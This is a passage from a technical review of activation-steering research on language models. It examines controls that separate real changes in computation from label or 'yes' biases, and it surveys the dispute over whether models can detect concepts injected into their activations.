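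Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, describe another effect that reassigning letters would miss. They built a vector in Gemma-3-4B from the difference between correct and wrong answers, then divided the test questions by which answer the unsteered model preferred. On both question sets, one about social bias and one about safety, steering favoured whichever answer the model already preferred, even when it was wrong. The vector seemed to strengthen existing preferences, though they tested steering in only one model. Such an effect would look like a gain in correctness on any test where the model is mostly right. Reporting results separately for questions the unsteered model gets right and wrong is an easy way to check for it.

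### A changed value that later steps use

Shih and colleagues instead constructed a case in which an edit clearly changes the information the model works from. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on a puzzle in which each move changes a position on a two-by-two grid and may flip a hidden bit, depending on the order of the moves. The model wrote down the position and the bit after every move.

The experimenters then edited the activations behind one written bit to encode the opposite value, without changing the text, and looked at the next bit. If the model works from the edited value, the next bit should match what the rules give for the edited state and the upcoming move. A vector that only promotes the token for 1 would fail this test, because the correct bit is sometimes 0.

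In two versions of the puzzle with different rules, the next bit matched the edited state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When the experimenters changed the upcoming move, the model's answer changed with it. They also copied in an activation from another run that had reached the same state but continued differently. The model followed the upcoming move in its own run in 80% and 90% of cases, and the other run's continuation in the rest. A model trained only on final answers didn't respond to the edit this way, so the result depends on training that taught the model to use its written states.

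A steering vector built for the first version of the puzzle produced the intended bit 64% of the time. It was more than twice as long as the successful edit, and at most 13% of its squared length lay in the directions that edit used, so it was not just a weaker form of the same edit, as the score alone would suggest.

The vectors for translation in Llama and verb tense in Qwen looked even less like a restored state, since they stopped working when shrunk to natural size. Shih and colleagues also tested vectors of this kind by reassigning labels. The prompt assigned the correct answer to one of two arbitrary labels, 0 or 1, and then to the other. Let g₀ be the change in preference for label 0 over label 1 when label 0 is correct, and g₁ the same change when label 1 is correct. Then

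S = (g₀ − g₁)/2

T = (g₀ + g₁)/2

S is the part of the steering effect that follows the correct answer, and T is the part that stays with the label. In Qwen, S was −0.32 and T was −1.09, so g₀ was −1.41 and g₁ was −0.78. Steering pushed Qwen towards label 1 in both cases, and more strongly when label 1 was wrong. In Llama, S was −0.25 and T was 0.23.

These vectors therefore don't encode "the correct answer" independently of its label. This rules out one explanation of how they work, but they could still encode some other kind of task information, since a vector that makes a model translate need not help it choose between labels.

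In a further test, the experimenters added a vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. If the model had quickly converted the vector into a task state of its own, the effect should have persisted after the subtraction. In all fourteen cases, the task-specific effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network.

### From output effect to changed computation

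Shih and colleagues arrange these results as three claims of increasing strength, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct output effect: the vector itself raises the answer's logit | Steering after the last layer changes the answer | Adding the output vector of "Yes" |
| Downstream control: later layers respond to the vector | Steering before those layers changes the answer | The translation and verb-tense vectors |
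| Changed computation: later steps use the new value | Set a new value, vary the next operation, and check that the result changes as the rules predict | The edited bit |

The translation and tense vectors belong in the second row because adding them after the last layer had almost no effect (6% and −3% of the effect of copying in the natural activations from the steered layer onward). But a vector in the second row may still reflect a letter preference. Gao's gradient vector moved the letters almost three times as far as the plain difference between output vectors did, so later layers can amplify a push on a letter.

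Few behaviours have rules as exact as the puzzle's, but an experimenter could approximate the third test for the anger vector and the bland email by varying the question. If steering makes the model judge the email hostile, the model should answer "No" when asked whether the email is friendly, and should advise the recipient differently from an unsteered model. These responses require different tokens, so pushing a single token would not produce all of them. Berg and Kaiser did something similar when they asked which zone a model would rather avoid.

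### Multiple choice against free writing

A vector can pass the remapping test without changing what a model writes. Gao and colleagues applied Panickssery's published vectors to two Llama 2 models, first with multiple-choice questions and then with open-ended ones. Three AI judges scored the open-ended replies from 0 to 10, and their scores correlated closely with human scores for 180 of the replies (0.93).

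| Behaviour | Model | Change in multiple-choice log-odds | Change in open-ended score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 13B | 3.81 | 2.72 (1.66 to 3.82) |
| Hallucination | 7B | 2.82 | 0.29 (−0.65 to 1.24) |
| Refusal | 13B | 3.76 | 0.10 (−0.16 to 0.44) |
| Refusal | 7B | 2.80 | −0.36 (−0.96 to 0.04) |
| Sycophancy | 13B | −0.66 | 0.49 (−0.04 to 1.13) |
| Sycophancy | 7B | −0.29 | 1.74 (1.00 to 2.55) |

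The refusal vector strongly shifted multiple-choice answers towards the refusing option but didn't make the models refuse more often in open-ended answers. The multiple-choice effect was about as large after the experimenters swapped A and B, so a preference for one letter doesn't explain it. At least in the smaller model, the sycophancy vector failed on multiple choice but worked in open-ended answers. Both tests showed a clear increase only for hallucination in the 13B model. The open-ended test used twice the steering strength, which may explain part of the difference between the sycophancy results but makes the refusal result harder to explain.

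Raj found a similar mixture in four models, with replies scored from 0 to 4. Sycophancy scores moved as intended, from 2.29 without steering to 1.35 with the vector subtracted and 2.77 with it added. For refusal, subtracting the vector lowered the score from 2.62 to 2.25, but adding it also lowered the score slightly, to 2.51. For hallucination, adding and subtracting the vector both raised the score from 1.86 to about 2.08, so the vector failed the two-sign test in free writing, although it had worked on multiple-choice questions. Some steered replies from Llama 3.1 never ended, a disruption that can't be seen in a single answer letter.

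Some findings from multiple-choice tests carry over to free writing. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found that a measure of how well a vector separates its two sets of training activations was a good guide to which layer to steer in both settings. They could also predict which individual questions steering would succeed on for some multiple-choice data sets, but these predictions became unreliable when the models wrote full replies. They rebuilt the vectors from written replies for the free-writing test, so using the wrong kind of vector doesn't explain the failure.

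### When only the answer matters

The remapping test is unnecessary for a system whose answer format never changes. If a company uses a model to sort emails into A and B, and steering makes it sort them correctly, the company doesn't need to know whether the vector changed a judgement or favoured a letter. But it still needs to know what the vector does to emails that the model already sorted correctly.

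In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) report an example in which Llama-3.2-1B had to classify whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. The model never chose "contradiction". Adding a vector near the end of the network raised its accuracy on the contradictions from 0% to 100%. But when the experimenters applied the same vector to statements that do follow, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model now labelled most of them contradictions. The vector had seemed to have no side effects only because they had applied it to the contradictions alone, which requires knowing the answers in advance.

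Two controls traced the improvement to the label token. Steering only the final label token gave the full improvement, while steering only the reasoning before it gave none. On three other reasoning tests, adding a constant to the label's logit without any steering produced the same accuracy as the steering vector.

A constant push can still improve accuracy at the right dose. Suppose the log-odds of "follows" are +5 for statements that do follow and +1 for contradictions, so the model always answers "follows". Subtracting 3 gives +2 and −2, which makes every answer correct. Subtracting 6 gives −1 and −5, and the model labels everything a contradiction. Yuan and Vlachos write that no dose restored accuracy on the contradictions without ruining it on the other cases, but their table of doses lists perfect accuracy on the whole benchmark at strengths from 0.25 to 1 and a collapse at 1.5. If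 the table is right, a weaker vector would have solved the company's problem. So would adding a constant to one logit, which is simpler and doesn't require access to the model's activations.

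## A dispute that turned on controls: can models detect injected concepts?

Since late 2025, researchers have used steering to test whether language models can detect changes to their own activations. The experimenter adds the vector for a concept such as "bread" to the model's activations and asks the model whether it detects an injected thought. Some models answer "yes" and name the concept. This looks like a limited form of introspection, but the vector could also produce the same reply by pushing the model towards "yes", by confusing it, or by making it write the concept's name. Researchers have spent a year devising controls to separate these explanations.

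### Asking about an injected thought

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first published in October 2025) describes the original test, which was run on Anthropic's Claude models. To build a vector for each of 50 words, Lindsey recorded the activation just before the model's reply to a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for other words. The test prompt explained that a researcher could inject thoughts into the model's activations and asked whether the model detected one. Lindsey added the vector to the activations starting just before the question and continuing until the end of the reply.

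A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept. The order matters because a model that has already mentioned the concept could infer the injection from its own text, much as Llama restarted after reading its own off-topic answers. In one reply, the model denied detecting anything, wrote that its mental state felt like "my typical amphitheaters", and then reported an injected thought about amphitheaters.

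Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. The prompt alone therefore doesn't produce the claim, but an injected vector that makes the model more likely to answer "yes" could.

To test for a general push toward "yes", Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer is "no". The share of "yes" answers didn't rise. This rules out a push strong enough to overturn a confident "no", but a weaker one could go undetected, because the same push changes a near-certain answer much less than a doubtful one.

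Injections can raise the rate of "yes" answers without the model naming anything. With another of Lindsey's prompts, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", affirmative answers rose from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 replies gave any sign that the model had recognised the injected concept.

Lindsey also injected random vectors. Opus 4.1 reported no injections until these vectors were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, four times the strength used in the main experiment. At that length, it reported an injection in 9 of 100 trials. Concept vectors are therefore more effective, but Opus 4.1 can report an injected thought even when the vector doesn't represent a known concept.

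Another control tested whether the model claimed to detect an injected concept only so that it could mention the concept. Lindsey told the model that if it detected nothing, it should talk about a concept of its choice. The detection rate was still 18%, so this explanation is unlikely.

### A word put in the model's mouth

Lindsey also combined an injection with a forced output. The prompt showed the model a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, and Lindsey prefilled the reply with an unrelated word such as "bread". Lindsey then asked the model whether it had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Opus 4.1 typically called it an accident. When Lindsey injected the vector for "bread" at the tokens of the earlier sentence, the model more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it.

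For each of 50 pairs of sentence and word, the prefilled word was the same in every condition, so the word alone can't explain the difference. Lindsey compared the injection with three controls:

- no injection;
- the vector for another, randomly chosen word at the same tokens, in case any injection makes the model accept the prefilled word;
- the vector for the prefilled word, injected only at the later question, in case it makes the model more agreeable while it answers.

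Injecting the matching vector at layers slightly past the middle of the model reduced the number of apologies. Injecting it at the later question had no similar effect. The model's verdict therefore depends on what its activations contained before the forced word.

These controls don't show that the model's answer depends on a record of what it intended to say. The answer may depend only on whether "bread" fits the sentence, and the injection may have added an association with bread to the stored activations for that sentence. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy the sentence word for word, but the injection could add this association without preventing accurate copying. Adding an ordinary mention of bread to the prompt would help test this. If the mention led the model to accept the word as often as the injection did, we could explain the result without assuming special access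 to earlier intentions.

The layer that worked best for detecting injected thoughts had no effect in this experiment, so evidence for one ability is weak evidence for the other.

### The confusion objection

In the LessWrong post *Introspection or confusion?*, Godet (2025) argued that the detection effect in small models comes from confusion. Godet asked Mistral-Small (22 billion parameters) whether it detected an injected thought, and allowed it to answer only "Yes" or "No". The control question was whether it believed that 1+1=3. Godet measured the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No", which can change long before the answer does.

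As the strength increased, this difference rose in much the same way on both questions. At a strength of about 6, Mistral answered that it detected a thought but still answered that the false sum was wrong. A researcher who looked only at these answers would have concluded that the control had passed. Godet then varied the injection layer at a fixed strength, and finally varied layer and strength together. Each time, the arithmetic question showed the same pattern as the detection question. Smaller Qwen and Llama models behaved similarly, and random vectors also produced the effect.

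Godet's explanation is that a heavily disturbed model has no strong preference between "Yes" and "No", so the difference between their logits ("Yes" minus "No") moves towards zero. If the model was confident in "No", the difference starts far below zero and rises because the model has become less certain (its entropy has increased), not because it prefers "Yes". A question whose correct answer is "Yes" can distinguish confusion from a push towards "Yes", because only confusion should make the model less sure of that answer. Godet's control question couldn't do this because its correct answer was "No".

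Replies to the post were mixed. One commenter repeated the test on Gemma 2 and found that injecting some concepts, such as "sandwich", shifted the answer to the detection question at strengths that left the answer to the control question unchanged. For "water", the two answers shifted much more alike. Godet's plots used a single vector, built from a greeting in capitals and the same greeting in lower case, so they couldn't show this variation between concepts.

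Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, reached Godet's conclusion for Llama 3.1 8B. They injected concepts at 40 combinations of layer and strength, and compared the change in the same logit difference on the detection question and on factual questions. The changes had a correlation of 0.999. The average gap between them matters more, because perfectly correlated effects can still differ in size. That gap, a difference-in-differences in log-odds, was −0.006 logits, which leaves no effect for detection to explain.

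An appendix reports the same two numbers for a different set of layers and strengths, and cites them as evidence of genuine sensitivity to the injection. That interpretation can't be right, because the answers to both questions shifted equally, as they would under a general bias. It is also unclear which layers and strengths produced the numbers. Still, the finding is strong evidence that a yes-or-no question can fail completely as a test of detection, at least in this model.

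### Turning the steering off before the question

In Lindsey's detection experiment, the vector was still active while the model answered. In *Small Models Can Introspect, Too* (2025), vgel instead steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during the first user message and a preset reply, then switched the steering off before asking about an injected thought. Only the KV cache could carry the effect to the answer, as in the valence experiments. The preset reply contained no meaningful text, so the model couldn't infer the injection from its own words.

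In sampled replies, Qwen denied detecting anything, so vgel measured the probability of "yes" directly. vgel also varied the first message. One version added a long explanation of how a model could access its earlier states. Another added the explanation but gave the wrong injection location, and a third replaced the explanation with filler text of the same length. The table shows the results for "cat", with changes converted to log-odds.

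| First message | "Yes" without injection | "Yes" with injection | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 0.150% | 0.522% | 1.3 |
| With explanation | 0.757% | 53.125% | 5.0 |
| With explanation, wrong location | 3.296% | 22.266% | 2.1 |
| With filler text | 0.020% | 4.199% | 5.4 |
| With explanation, factual questions | 0.001% | 0.005% | about 1.6 |

vgel took the difference between 53% and 4% as a sign that the explanation helped by more than its length. In log-odds, however, the filler text produced at least as large a change. The explanation mainly raised the starting point, from which a similar change is far more visible. The wrong location is better evidence that the prompt's content matters, because it reduced the change itself.

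The log-odds also answer Godet's objection for this model. Confusion should have the greatest effect where the model starts out most certain. The factual questions started furthest from even odds, yet their log-odds moved much less than the detection question's with the same explanation. Rounding makes the factual figure imprecise, but it is probably between 1.1 and 2.4, well below the detection question's 5.0. With the short prompt, however, the detection question's log-odds moved no more than those of the factual questions. Godet also used a short prompt, so the two studies conflict less than their titles suggest.

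In *Latent Introspection* (February 2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues extended this design to nine concepts, 24 prompts and four kinds of control question. With an accurate description of the injection and the long explanation, the average probability of "yes" rose from 0.8% to 39.9%. Without the explanation, it rose from 0.2% to 0.3%.

| Control questions | Example | Largest average change |
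|---|---|---|
| Answer is clearly "no" | Can humans breathe underwater without equipment? | under 0.2 points |
| Answer is clearly "yes" | Is water composed of hydrogen and oxygen? | under 0.2 points |
| No correct answer | Does pineapple belong on pizza? | 8.0 points |
| Answer is "no", but the model is unreliable | Do snakes have eyelids? | 25.8 points |

The first two rows are insensitive controls, although they look like the strongest. The log-odds of "yes" on the detection question rise by about 4.4. The same increase would raise the probability of "yes" on a factual question from 0.001% to only 0.08%, which is still a change of under 0.2 points. The pizza question is a better test, because the same increase would take it from 50% to 99%. It actually changed by at most 8 points, which rules out a uniform push towards "yes".

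A control question that the model already answers at even odds can't rule out confusion, because confusion would push answers towards even odds anyway. The most troublesome result is therefore that, under several prompts, answers to the snake question and similar questions shifted more than answers to the detection question did. Some of the detection effect may occur because injections tend to change answers that the model is unsure about.

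Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. But *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out that vectors of equal length can disrupt a model by different amounts, so a more disruptive random vector might still have had an effect.

The effect also depended on the wording in ways that no simple account of detection predicts. When a poetic text replaced the explanation, Qwen answered "yes" 47% of the time without an injection and less often with one. Adding the explanation improved accuracy in both Qwen models tested but lowered it in Llama 3.3 70B from 75.2% to 37.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

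### Questions closer to the target

A question about snakes differs from a question about injected thoughts in many ways. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) wrote controls that were closer to the detection question. They tested Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B with 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 3.6–53.9% of its coherent replies and Llama in 4.3–31.7%. Neither model reported one in the trials without steering (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama).

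They first repeated the standard control with 20 questions and 15,000 steered trials per model. Among the questions that Qwen answered correctly without steering, steering clearly raised the rate of "yes" on only one, which asked whether the model had a special interest in fruits. In Llama, the only such question was whether snakes have eyelids. The control therefore showed little sign of a general bias towards "yes".

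The same results suggest that steering may have confused Qwen. Without steering, it wrongly answered "yes" when asked whether it could remember previous conversations and whether household fires can destroy diamonds. With steering, it answered "yes" only about half the time (54.0% and 51.5%). A drift towards uncertainty would explain this drop better than a push towards "yes", which wouldn't lower the rates. The evidence is weak, because the experimenters asked each question only once without steering.

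They then changed the event described in the detection prompt but kept the framing, in which the event happens on half of the trials. At layer 30 and the highest strength, Qwen claimed to feel that it had hands in 29% of coherent replies, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. The detection rate was higher, averaging 53.9% at that layer across strengths. But at many other layers, Qwen was just as likely to report an injection into a different model, about which it had no evidence, so detection reports at those layers can't support a claim of introspection.

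At the remaining layers, the gap between 53.9% and 29% favours detection but doesn't prove it. The unsteered models answered "no" to all of these questions, but 30 correct answers are compatible with an error rate of up to about 10%. If unsteered models wrongly answer "yes" more often to the detection question than to the question about hands, steering that pushes both answers equally towards "yes" would still produce a gap.

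Lederman and Mahowald also used the logit lens, a method that applies the model's output vectors to its activations at earlier layers to see which tokens score highest. Even when the models went on to deny an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times its unsteered value. On the factual questions, steering tended to lower this ratio. Each steered question is compared with the same question unsteered, so different starting points can't explain the result. This is strong evidence against a general push towards "yes" in these models, although Lederman and Mahowald report the check only for the factual questions, not for the cow or the hands.

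They found a flaw in one of their own controls. They had argued in an earlier version of the study that Qwen had direct access to its own state, because at some layers it reported injections into itself more often than injections into another model. But the prompt about the other model was much longer. When they made the prompts about Qwen equally long, its reports also became rare at the early layers. When they used a short prompt about another model, reports became more frequent, though often still less frequent than Qwen's reports about itself. They withdrew the conclusion because the original control had changed both the prompt's length and its subject.

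### Detecting and naming

Confusion alone wouldn't make a model write "bread", but ordinary steering can. A bread vector makes the word more likely whether or not the model has detected anything, so naming the concept correctly doesn't settle the dispute.

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a forced output to measure whether a model can name an injected concept separately from whether it reports detecting one. They prefilled the reply with "Yes", followed by a claim to detect an injected thought and the start of a sentence about its subject, which the model then completed. The forced identification rate is the share of injected trials in which the model names the right concept. Unlike the ordinary success rate, it counts correct answers even when the model would otherwise have denied detecting the concept.

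In Gemma 3 27B, detection was most frequent when concepts were injected at the middle layers, but the forced identification rate kept rising towards the late layers. Removing the direction associated with refusals made the model readier to report an injection, raising the detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and the rate of false reports from 0% to 7.3%. It did not make the model better at naming the concept, which it got right in about the same share of trials with a reported detection as before (38%, compared with 43%).

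Forced identification measures how easily the model can produce the concept's name, so it can't show that the model recognised an injection. To show that, the experimenter needs to know how often steering alone produces the name. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), which tested models that process images and text, asked for the main object in a picture and the first word that came to mind, without mentioning injected thoughts. Among the models that followed this instruction, only Gemma 3 27B named the concept more often when asked about thoughts than it did in this control. In the others, naming the concept gave no evidence of anything beyond ordinary steering.

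Lederman and Mahowald go further and argue that detection doesn't use the concept at all. Qwen guessed "apple" in 74.8% of the 4,733 cases where it reported an injection but named the wrong concept. Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple", at 21.3%. If the models had access to the content of the injection, their mistakes should have resembled the injected concept.

The grading rules weaken this argument. The judge had to count a guess as correct if it was at all related to the concept, so the wrong guesses were unrelated by definition. The excess of "apple" guesses still suggests that Qwen often falls back on a default word, but it doesn't show that near misses were no more common than chance would predict.

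Confining the injection to the prompt gave better evidence. When the experimenters stopped steering before Qwen began its reply, it reported injections about as often as it did with continued steering, so the reports don't depend on a vector that promotes "yes" while the model writes. Qwen named the correct concept much less often after injections at the middle and late layers, so much of the naming at those layers came from continued steering. At layers 20 to 40, however, stopping early made no clear difference to naming, so some information about the concept must have reached the reply through the cache.

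Pearson-Vogel's group also found such information. With the steering off, they gave Qwen a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts and used the logit lens to see which number its late layers favoured. Under the best prompt, the choices carried 1.66 bits of information about the injected concept, out of a possible 3.17. The choice was right 99.9% of the time for "programming" but never for "cats" or "bread". Because the numbers were shuffled, the injection can't have produced these results just by making the concept's name more likely. But a model with traces of programming in its cache may choose "programming" from a list without detecting that anyone put them there, a limit that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge.

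### How an injection unlocks a "yes"

Macar's group also tested whether some vectors merely point along a direction that promotes "yes". If so, reversing a vector should reverse its effect. They sampled pairs of concepts that Gemma detected easily and steered along the difference between the two concepts' vectors. In 23.3% of pairs, the difference vector and its opposite both led to reports of an injection. Lindsey's reversed concept vectors had also worked about as well as the originals at a suitable strength.

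A single "yes" direction can't explain these results, because its effect would reverse when the sign is flipped. But the effects of generic disruption typically don't reverse either. A detector of unusual activations should respond to a push in either direction, and so should a confused model, so the two-sign test can't distinguish detection from confusion.

The experimenters found features in Gemma that favour the answer "No". These "gates" are generally most active without steering and become less active as an injection grows stronger in either direction. Returning 200 of them to their unsteered values during an injection cut the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying their steered values into runs without an injection made Gemma report an injected thought in up to 25.1% of trials. Restoring the gates' unsteered values lowered the forced identification rate much less, from 57.7% to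 46.2%, so naming the injected concept relies largely on other parts of the model.

This explains how an injection leads to a "yes", but whether that "yes" counts as detection depends on which questions the gates control. Many of the gates are active in text that gives negative answers to questions in general. If an injection suppressed them equally when the model was asked whether humans can breathe underwater, they would be a mechanism for Godet's confusion. The case for a detector would be much stronger if the injection suppressed them only when the model was asked about injected thoughts.

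Gemma's base model, which hasn't been trained as an assistant, reported an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one. The trained assistant made no false reports but still reported some real injections. A general push towards "yes" shouldn't need this training to appear, although training also lowers the rate of "yes" answers that any push starts from.

### Asking where instead of whether

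Asking a model where a concept was injected avoids the problem with yes-or-no questions. Hahami and colleagues showed models five sentences, injected a concept into one of them, and asked which it was. They repeated the test with the injection in each position, which cancelled any preference for a particular number. At the best layer and strength, Llama 3.1 8B was right about 88% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The yes-or-no question had shown no detection in the same model. The 3-billion-parameter Llama reached about 65%, and the 1-billion-parameter model did no better than chance.

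These are the best results from a sweep, and the ability is real at some injection strengths but not general. In a version with ten sentences, Llama 3.1 8B reached 100% at the best setting but averaged only 16.8% across layers and strengths, compared with 10% for guessing.

Godet had devised a test of this kind after the earlier post, and he later commented that its success in small models had changed his mind. He suggested that small models may detect injections but be unwilling to report them. That fits the finding that models reported injections more often when Macar's group removed the refusal direction.

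Localisation rules out a uniform push towards any answer, and confusion alone wouldn't lead the model to the right sentence. But an injection may still make one sentence stand out in the cache, so that the model gives its number in reply to almost any question about the list. Berg and Kaiser had the same problem with the names of their zones, and solved it by asking the opposite question. Here, the experimenter could ask which sentence is the shortest, or which one certainly contains no injected thought. If the model still chose the altered sentence, its success at localisation would show only that injections attract attention.

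### Why the studies disagree

The evidence only partly supports the idea that the findings conflict because large models detect injected concepts while small models show bias.

| Study | Model | Effect on factual questions answered "no" | Effect on the detection question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | No rise in "yes" answers | Detects and names the concept in about 20% of trials |
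| Godet | Mistral 22B | Logit difference rises | Rises in a similar way |
| Hahami and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Logit difference rises | Rises equally |
| vgel | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Log-odds rise by about 1.6 | 5.0 with the explanation, 1.3 without it |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | Few "yes" answers; middle-layer ratio tends to fall | Detection in 3.6–53.9% of coherent replies; middle-layer ratio rises |

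The studies also used different measures. Lindsey counted answers, while Godet measured logits, which can reveal a shift too small to change the answer. The results for Claude and Mistral therefore don't directly contradict each other. Lederman and Mahowald's middle-layer ratios are closer to a fair comparison, and they suggest a real difference between those large models and the small ones.

The prompts matter at least as much. The same 32-billion-parameter Qwen behaves like Mistral with a short prompt and quite differently with a long one. Doses are hard to compare because a strength of 2 in Claude and a strength of 20 in Qwen are in different units. The studies also chose their settings differently. Lindsey reported the rate at the best layer and strength, vgel steered the middle layers based on earlier research, and Hahami and colleagues reported the yes-or-no test at all 40 combinations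 of layer and strength. Keeping the vector active during the answer probably matters less in large models, since stopping it early barely changed Qwen3-235B's detection rate. Nobody has run all of these models with the same prompts, at doses matched by their effect on unrelated text, and scored every question in log-odds.

The best-supported claim is that some models respond to an injection in a way that depends on the question, and that a uniform push towards "yes" can't explain this. This doesn't establish that they detect a change to their activations as such. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, who found that models which report injections can't reliably distinguish them from matched changes to the input text. Such a model may be reporting only that something about the conversation is odd. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues leave open whether the signal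 in Qwen would distinguish injections from matched text changes.
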